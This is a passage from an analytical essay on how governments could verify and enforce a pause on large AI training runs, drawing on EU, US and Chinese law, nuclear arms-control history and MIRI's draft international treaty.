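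Two weeks later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own statements (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In October it was still reviewing the replies to its requests, which had also gone to Chinese companies. Arab 48 points out that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

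### A $6 billion fine

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Article 101*, as the European Commission publishes it, a developer risks it by breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Its maximum fine would therefore be at least

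0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion.

By failing to report a run, Meta would mainly avoid the cost of evaluations and perhaps some weeks of delay. Even if that were worth a few hundred million dollars, the maximum fine would be many times larger. The fine would be a much weaker deterrent if the same law enforced a pause. A developer that paid it would keep the model, so cheating is profitable whenever the gain G exceeds p × q × L. If the chance p of timely detection is 0.8 and the maximum fine is certain to follow, the fine deters gains of up to $4.8 billion, far less than the $100 billion gain in the earlier deposit example.

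A fine is also not certain. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, since 2023. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a violation but fines on only three companies, ranging from €120 million to €550 million. If q were 3 in 20, the fine would deter Meta only from violations worth less than $720 million. That ratio is crude, because some cases are still open and the Commission has closed others after companies made concessions. Withdrawing a model from Europe might cost Meta more than the fine, but Meta could keep using the model elsewhere.

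Fines are an even weaker deterrent for smaller developers. For a developer with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. B's run would cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a well-funded start-up without sales could treat the fine as a modest extra expense.

### Washington and the states

The US federal government had its own compute-reporting requirement for less than 15 months. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their safety tests and their protection of model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which helped regulators judge whether the declared runs were plausible. In September 2024 the Commerce Department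 proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

California's SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law clearly covers some unreleased models. But it doesn't require developers to report how much compute they used, since compute only determines which developers the law covers. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments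 in 2026, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

| | Trigger | Who gets the reports | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
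| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, while California only makes developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Audits could make compute figures much more believable, because an auditor can compare them with purchase orders, electricity bills and logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips. But if audits are annual, an auditor might not discover a forbidden training run until long after it ended.

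The state penalties are tiny for the largest companies. In 2025 Meta took in $1 million about every three minutes. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two US senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, proposed a federal AI Safety Board in September 2026, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting all 116 days of B's run would cost at most $29 million, about a tenth of the cost of the run itself. A daily penalty at least gives the developer a reason to stop early.

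### In China, the duties start with the service

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but it has no general requirement that developers report training compute. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A related standard calls for providers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions about risks such as incitement against the state and discrimination. Officials can also require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data. Violations can lead to warnings, suspension of the service, or penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

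These rules do not require a developer to notify anyone before or during a large training run. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a company could train one with 10^27 FLOP and use it internally without a filing. The Chinese government could presumably get the compute figure by asking the developer, but an American inspector checking a declared run would find no official record of its compute in those filings.

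### What a national law adds

A national law lets a government punish a specific company. If a developer in country B secretly breaks the pause, B's government can fine it and show country A that the state kept its promise. The two governments can then settle the matter without ending the agreement. But the law also gives B an easy excuse. B's government could order the training run itself, blame and fine the developer when A finds out, and later repay the fine through a government contract.

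Domestic regulators also have powers that foreign inspectors rarely get. An American state attorney general can subpoena emails and purchase records, and an employee who lies to federal investigators risks prison. These powers are especially useful against false compute figures because a subpoena can turn up records that a developer didn't supply for technical checks.

Employees can expose missing records too. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. But that protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs would know far more than they do about hidden compute, but might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU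 has opened a confidential tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Financial rewards might encourage more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, while the AI Act offers no reward. Ten percent of Meta's maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to persuade many engineers.

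Whistleblower laws usually don't protect people who disclose information to foreign or international bodies. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act shields employees who confidentially disclose trade secrets to federal, state or local officials to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or international inspectors. In China, an engineer who gave compute records to a foreign inspectorate could face charges under the laws on state secrets or espionage. A and B would therefore have to extend their whistleblower laws to cover disclosures to the inspectorate, and A would still have to trust B's courts to protect someone who had embarrassed B's government.

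### When a government prefers not to enforce

Even a very large penalty is useless if officials don't apply it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. App stores that kept distributing it risked penalties of $5,000 per American user, or about $850 billion for the 170 million users TikTok claimed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that instruction while he looked for a buyer. Nobody paid a penalty, so q in the earlier formula was zero even though L was huge.

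Courts are unlikely to force a federal agency to enforce a reporting law, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. State laws make enforcement less dependent on the federal government, since California's attorney general can sue a developer even when federal officials don't want to. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Foreign governments can also apply pressure, but that same month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from the United States.

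These laws are even less likely to uncover secret state projects. If country A suspects that country B's army is training a model, it can learn almost nothing from a law that covers only B's companies. A model that a defence ministry trains for its own use never enters the EU market, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China's measures exempt any model not offered to the public. An American state generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations.

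### Figures that stay with the regulator

Even when B enforces its law honestly, A may never see the figures that developers report. The European Commission must protect business secrets in its files. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include how much compute each one used. California exempts developers' reports to its emergency office from public-records requests. Developers will report more candidly if they know competitors can't read the figures. But a treaty partner needs at least some of those figures, so A and B would have to change their confidentiality laws to let their regulators share compute totals.

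A could also collect figures directly from B's companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. This works as long as the developer wants European customers, but a fine would be much harder to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. The approach is weaker still between the United States and China, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Developers from both countries supply models to Europe, so the Commission may be better placed than either government to compare their figures, if both governments allowed it to share them.

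A developer may be unable to obey one country's law without breaking another's. If the European Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 for its evaluators while the American export restriction of June 2026 applied, Anthropic would have risked a fine in Europe for refusing and a penalty in the United States for agreeing. China's Data Security Law could put a Chinese developer in the same position. A treaty could require each government to license such access in advance, but a government could still block an inspection simply by delaying the licence.

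## What nuclear arms treaties show about detecting and answering violations

Even if each government enforces its own laws, governments still have to monitor each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, monitored each other's nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, with no court or regulator above them. They were fairly good at detecting violations and much worse at responding to them.

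### Three inspections or seven

In the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake. In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2016), a diplomatic oral history, an American participant recalls that the United States would not accept a plan without on-site inspection of suspicious tremors. The Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

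Moscow and Washington bargained over how many visits to allow each year. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three and Washington wanted 20. Moscow then withdrew its offer, but in December 1962 it again said it would accept two or three. Kennedy replied that his negotiator had already lowered the American request from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven. In April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report, described a Western offer of about 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. That was close to Moscow's figure, but the two sides still didn't agree.

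Science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 tremors a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 14 percent chance of finding a test, and visiting seven raises the chance to 31 percent. A seismologist can calculate those percentages but can't say whether 31 percent is enough. That depends on what Moscow would gain from a secret test, how much it feared exposure, and how much doubt the US Senate would accept before ratifying a treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, therefore calls both inspection numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

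Better instruments could have helped more than extra visits. If seismographs had ruled out all but 20 of the tremors, three visits would have had a 60 percent chance of finding a test. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written in March 1963, reported doubts that on-site inspection was still needed after advances in seismology. Geography might have helped too. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in two remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. Inspectors there would have seen few Soviet secrets, but neither government had made a specific proposal based on this.

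The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. Two countries could similarly restrict only the AI training runs they can detect without inspections. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years, and AI developers would presumably move their work to whatever an AI treaty left out.

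### One missile, two launchers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also station up to 30 monitors beside one of the other's missile factories. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and the inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

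Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. American inspectors were no longer there to look for it, and they might have missed it anyway because they could have visited only declared sites.

The INF Treaty let both sides test long-range missiles from a fixed launcher if they meant to put them on ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful by itself. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. A country could similarly hide a large training run by declaring it as two permitted ones.

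The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008 and began telling members of Congress in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, without describing the missile or the evidence. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the US government withheld these details to protect its sources. Coats, the US intelligence chief, said Russia repeatedly asked for more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation.

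Russia did not acknowledge that its 9M729 missile existed until the United States published the name in late 2017, and even then it insisted that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres. The INF Treaty's commission for such disputes, which consisted of the parties themselves, met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned missiles. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729, gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and left the treaty on 2 August.

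The slow response did limited military harm. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant advantage. According to American officials, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles by about 2019. Before the treaty, the Soviet Union had more than 15 times as many intermediate-range missiles. Russia also couldn't copy its first missile as easily as B could copy a forbidden model.

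The penalty was weak. The United States announced economic measures against the companies involved and began researching its own missile, but its main response was to end the treaty, which freed Russia to deploy the 9M729 openly. This came close to the "tails we're even" outcome that Iklé had warned about. Russia lost the limits on American missiles but kept the weapon it had built while the United States was obeying the rules.

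### New START: counting warheads under a cloth

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each side made all 18 in the first year and that together they exchanged about 1,800 notifications. The two sides had made 328 inspections in total when the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

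In a typical inspection, the host first listed how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host opened its front end. A soft cover over the warheads hid their design but let the inspectors count them. The checks on B's training run would also begin with a commitment, followed by random sampling.

Russia ended this arrangement openly. On 8 August 2022 it refused to let inspections resume, blaming travel restrictions imposed over its invasion of Ukraine. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. The United States declared Russia non-compliant on 31 January 2023, and three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. His conditions for resuming included an end to American support for Ukraine and the participation of France and the United Kingdom in arms control talks, according to the Federation of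 American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sending its own data. It also refused Russian inspections, among other measures the State Department (2023) set out on 1 June 2023. The United States kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989, which was sensible because those notices reduce the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack. A and B could similarly keep reporting dangerous AI accidents to each other while suspending everything else.

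It was obvious that Russia had shut out the inspectors, but without them its warheads were harder to count. In March 2022 Russia had declared 1,474, which was 76 below the limit. American officials later concluded from satellites and other intelligence that it "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, though they couldn't be sure. A few extra warheads hardly matter when both countries have well over a thousand, whereas a single undeclared training run might be the entire violation of an AI agreement.

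In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). With no inspections or data exchanges, that restraint rests on each side's ability to respond if the other exceeds them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and that Russia could do so relatively quickly. If B secretly gained a decisive lead in AI, A might have no comparable response.

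### What the inspectors found in North Korea

An international inspectorate can also investigate violations. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons, and its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the radioactive decay products in them indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several batches. Within months the IAEA knew that the declaration was probably false, but it did not know how much plutonium was missing.

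American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites that might hold evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board declared North Korea non-compliant and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

In May the Council adopted resolution 825, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, which China opposed. The United States then negotiated a separate deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until late 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2003 it left the NPT. The IAEA referred the case to the Council again, without result. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

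| | Violation | First detected | Public accusation | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Secret missile tests from the late 2000s | 2008 | July 2014 | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
| New START | Blocked inspections, August 2022 | At once | January 2023 | US withholds data and access, June 2023 |
| North Korea | False plutonium declaration, May 1992 | Within months | April 1993 | UN sanctions, October 2006 |

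The fastest of these accusations took almost six months. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish six training runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another.

Many governments would have dismissed an accusation based only on American satellite images, but the IAEA's inspectors had measurements of their own. The agency can also report that it has been unable to verify a state's compliance without proving that the state is building a bomb, so a refusal to open a building can itself be grounds for a report. An AI agreement should copy this rule, since A would otherwise have to prove what was happening inside a building it couldn't enter.

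The International Atomic Energy Agency could not force access to the waste sites or punish North Korea. Either step required the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto sanctions and there was no snapback mechanism like the one later used against Iran.

### Why Baker thinks AI could be manageable

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from this history. Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six verification approaches described earlier, wrote it as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He considers rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. He calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear agreement faced one at least as great, but states still adopted the agreement and it worked.

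Baker's first comparison concerns secrecy. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and states have let IAEA inspectors work near secret uranium centrifuges. Both are precedents for an AI agreement, where a state may not want to reveal the locations of its data centres and a developer may not want foreign inspectors near its machines. Baker also expects inspections to cost roughly as much as the nuclear ones or less. The IAEA's 2022 verification budget was about $150 million, little more than half the cost of B's declared training run.

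Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can easily strengthen later. The second condition reflects a lesson from the IAEA's worst failure. Its original agreements covered declared facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while bound by them. Iraq came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, parts of which were in buildings next to ones inspectors visited.

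Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location. But each state had to accept it separately, and many still hadn't when Baker wrote. The IAEA adopted other changes, such as new inspection technology, much faster because they needed only a majority vote. A and B should therefore let their technical experts update inspection methods without a new treaty. Even with the protocol, the IAEA still needs help from intelligence agencies. By the time Baker wrote, the IAEA had investigated secret facilities in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly on tips from those agencies.

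Baker's main evidence is that the strongest systems have had no known major failures. For example, the seismic network built for a later, complete test ban detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But Baker acknowledges that few violators have tested these systems. If a system detected all three of the serious attempts it faced, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent at 95 percent confidence. Any violations that stayed secret would also be missing from the record.

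The first preparation is the largest part of the problem, because nobody has yet shown that such checks work on a large training run when the operator is trying to cheat. Baker makes a good case that politics need not prevent AI verification if the technology works, but we can't conclude from nuclear history that the technology will work.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley is less hopeful. He considers a treaty like A and B's first promise, which would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He argues that even assuming both countries want warning of what the other is doing, familiar verification problems can make one another worse.

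To check B's training run, A might collect data on B's chips, their connections and how heavily B uses them. A could also learn from this data how quickly B can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. A could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so B would offer less of it. A would then be less certain that B was complying. Opponents of the treaty in A could use that doubt to demand more access, which would make B more worried about spying.

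Whether better analysis prevents an agreement depends on how much more A learns from each piece of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A needs 20 data releases a month, each of which reveals one unit of B's secrets, and that B will tolerate losing 25 units, so they can agree. If better analysis let A reach the same confidence with 10 releases but extracted three units from each, B would lose 30 units and refuse. If it extracted only two units from each, B would lose 20, as before, and the agreement would survive.

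Daley wants the parties to build in "filterability", so that the inspected state can verify what the inspecting state collected, kept and passed on. The cover over New START's warheads was a simple filter, while hashes, pass-or-fail results and zero-knowledge proofs are more elaborate. Daley doubts that engineers have shown these would work against a determined state. Even a perfect filter controls only the official channel, and the inspecting state would combine what it learned there with satellite images, research papers and hiring records.

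His argument is plausible, but he gives no case in which better monitoring ruined an agreement. The test-ban talks suggest that better monitoring can also help, because the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded from 20 to seven as seismology improved. But a monitor inside a data centre could reveal far more than a seismograph outside the Soviet Union, which detected very little except explosions and earthquakes.

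Daley's other warning seems better supported by history. During the test-ban debates, scientists worked out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This would have been difficult to do in secret, but opponents of a ban treated the mere possibility as disqualifying. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about a hidden room of 16 chips. To make that argument harder to use, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating they need to detect, and that they test detection methods together. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the later test ban, which is far too slow for AI.

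### Chips are not missiles

Inspectors who find a missile of a banned type have proof of a violation, but finding a chip doesn't show whether it is serving a hospital or training a forbidden model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. In Daley's summary, missiles in silos are easy to distinguish and observe, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres between the two because they are large and visible but do many kinds of work. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology such as AI.

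That objection is too sweeping, because uranium has civilian uses too. The IAEA routinely checks that nuclear fuel stays in power stations, so its work is a better model for chips than the missile treaties. But its inspectors can measure uranium, and swabs can pick up traces of it long after someone has moved the rest. Baker points out that nothing similar is known for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts have no agreed test for whether an AI system will cause harm. The lack of a test matters less for a limit on compute, which inspectors can enforce without judging how dangerous a model is.

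Inspections are harder to agree on when data centres are privately owned. Governments own missile bases and can order them to admit inspectors, but companies own most of the important data centres and compete with one another. Countries without nuclear weapons had a similar concern about nuclear power, fearing that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. Nuclear-armed states eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. A government that wants to inspect another country's companies should likewise expect to open its own to inspection. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI developers can change global security faster than governments can write rules for them.

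Chips also go out of date much faster than missiles, which can stay in service for decades. The INF Treaty's exception for fixed launchers was at least 20 years old when Russia exploited it, whereas new training methods could make a definition of "training run" obsolete within a year or two. But fast turnover helps inspectors in one way. Any plutonium that North Korea hid in 1992 is still usable in a weapon, while chips that B hides today will be slow and inefficient within ten years, although better algorithms may make up for that.

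## A draft US-China treaty to halt large training runs, and the response to a breach

In November 2025, four researchers on MIRI's governance team published a draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It sets out in advance how to respond to a violation, whereas the nuclear treaties largely left each government to work out its own response. The researchers want to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They admit that they aren't policymakers or experts in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. But the draft is specific enough for us to trace who would decide what after a suspected violation.

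### What the draft would prohibit

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. B's declared run of 2 × 10^26 would be 200 times that limit. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party would have to report it before it started, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no oversight. People could go on using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

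The draft is inconsistent about training runs in the middle band. Article IV requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, while MIRI's commentary describes reporting without approval. Under Article IV, China could stop an American university from training even a modest model, and the United States could do the same in China.

The draft treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored building. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't establish what a site's chips were computing, the operator would have to switch them off.

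Each party would have 120 days to gather its clusters and register them. But in its appendix, MIRI expects governments to register clusters of 100 chips by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Even an honest government would therefore probably be in breach on day 121, which would give a rival an easy excuse to stop complying. A staged deadline that starts with the largest sites, which MIRI mentions as an alternative, would be safer.

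Article VIII restricts research that could make the other limits useless, including work on better training methods, training spread over many sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and more efficient chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers and track where people who used to do restricted work now work. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

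### A council of two

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A technical body under a Director-General would receive reports and coordinate inspections. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

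Suppose A and B are the two members, and B secretly starts a training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 hidden H100s, which will take 29 days. On day 10, an informer tells A where the building is. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so A doesn't have to prove what B intends.

A notifies the Director-General, the Council and B. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. On day 15 it replies that the building is a military weather centre. A asks for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. If the Council approved it that day, B would have to open the building by day 16, when the run would still have 13 days left. Until then, officials could watch the building and search anyone who left. The table shows who decides at each step.

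| Step | Time allowed | Who decides | Can B block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports its suspicion | No limit | A | No |
| B explains | 5 days | B | It can give an empty answer |
| Inspection of the building | 24 hours after approval | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Choice of inspectors | No limit | A and B together | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | No limit | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Trade limits, asset freezes, visa bans | No limit | Any party | No |
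| Sabotage, seizure or attack | No limit | Any party with credible evidence | Only by resisting |
| Review of that attack | No limit | Council, by consensus | Yes, and so can A |

The draft has no rule that excludes an accused member from the vote, so B can block every formal step after its own reply, and A can then only act alone. MIRI partly intends this. It expects the United States and China each to verify and enforce the treaty independently, and the technical body would pass everything it received to both. But other governments would then have to decide whether to believe A or B without an inspection report.

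Restoring the Chemical Weapons Convention's default, which MIRI reversed when it modelled its inspections on the convention, would remove much of this problem. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. On a council of two, both members would have to vote against it, so A could inspect any site in B unless A itself objected, up to the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. B might still refuse entry, but a refusal is much easier to prove than a training run. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a serious dispute.

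### Suspending the treaty

If B won't open the building, A could suspend the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret run at ten times the limit clearly qualifies, but submitting a register a week late does not. If the treaty has many parties, the others can suspend it by unanimous agreement. One of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. Its drafters had disarmament treaties in mind for that last clause, which would also suit a training pause.

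China has joined the Vienna Convention, and the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law without having joined. A state that wants to suspend a treaty should give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. State A could fairly claim urgency because the run had two weeks left.

The timing of the accusation also matters. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, Hungary ended its treaty with Czechoslovakia in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because building the diversion works was not yet a breach. MIRI's draft avoids this problem for hidden data centres by making the failure to declare them a violation, so A wouldn't have to wait for B to train anything.

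But suspending the whole treaty would free B to train openly, just as the end of the INF Treaty freed Russia to deploy its missile. Article 60 also allows a state to suspend part of a treaty, so A could penalise B without immediately ending the pause. A could stop admitting B's inspectors and approving chip shipments to B, while continuing to observe the training limit.

### Countermeasures and their conditions

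A could also take a countermeasure by withholding something it owes B under another agreement, such as low tariffs. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001, in articles that courts and governments widely follow. A must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before that. The countermeasure must aim to make B comply and must be proportionate to the injury. It can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and A must stop once B complies.

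Many penalties don't need this justification. If A has never promised B visas or export licences, it can lawfully refuse them whether or not B cheated. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

Proportionality would probably not be A's main difficulty. In 1978 France stopped an American airline from landing passengers in Paris because it had switched them to a smaller plane in London. The United States responded by moving to bar some French flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitration tribunal accepted this, partly because the dispute involved a principle as well as lost ticket sales. A could similarly argue that the harm from a forbidden training run goes beyond any money A loses.

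Deciding when to end the countermeasure would be harder. If B finished the run on day 29, compliance would presumably mean deleting the model, and A couldn't verify that B had kept no copy. So A might continue the countermeasure for years, while B insisted it had complied long ago.

A also acts at its own risk. If the building really was a weather centre, A would have broken international law, and B could take countermeasures of its own.

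The International Law Commission left open whether states not injured by a violation may also take countermeasures. In MIRI's draft, the parties recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten all of them, and A's allies could cite that clause to argue that B had injured them too.

### Bombing a data centre

Article XII of the draft would allow any party with credible evidence to sabotage another state's AI development, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The draft calls these steps Protective Actions and treats them as a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council where time allows. A party that acts would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

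MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is the weakest legal argument in the draft. The Charter prohibits force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, but training a model isn't an attack, and it may be impossible to know beforehand whether the model will be dangerous. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing.

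The parties couldn't agree to a looser rule, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties. A's best argument would be that B consented in advance by signing Article XII. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid once the government objects, and B would certainly object. MIRI also cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law permits it.

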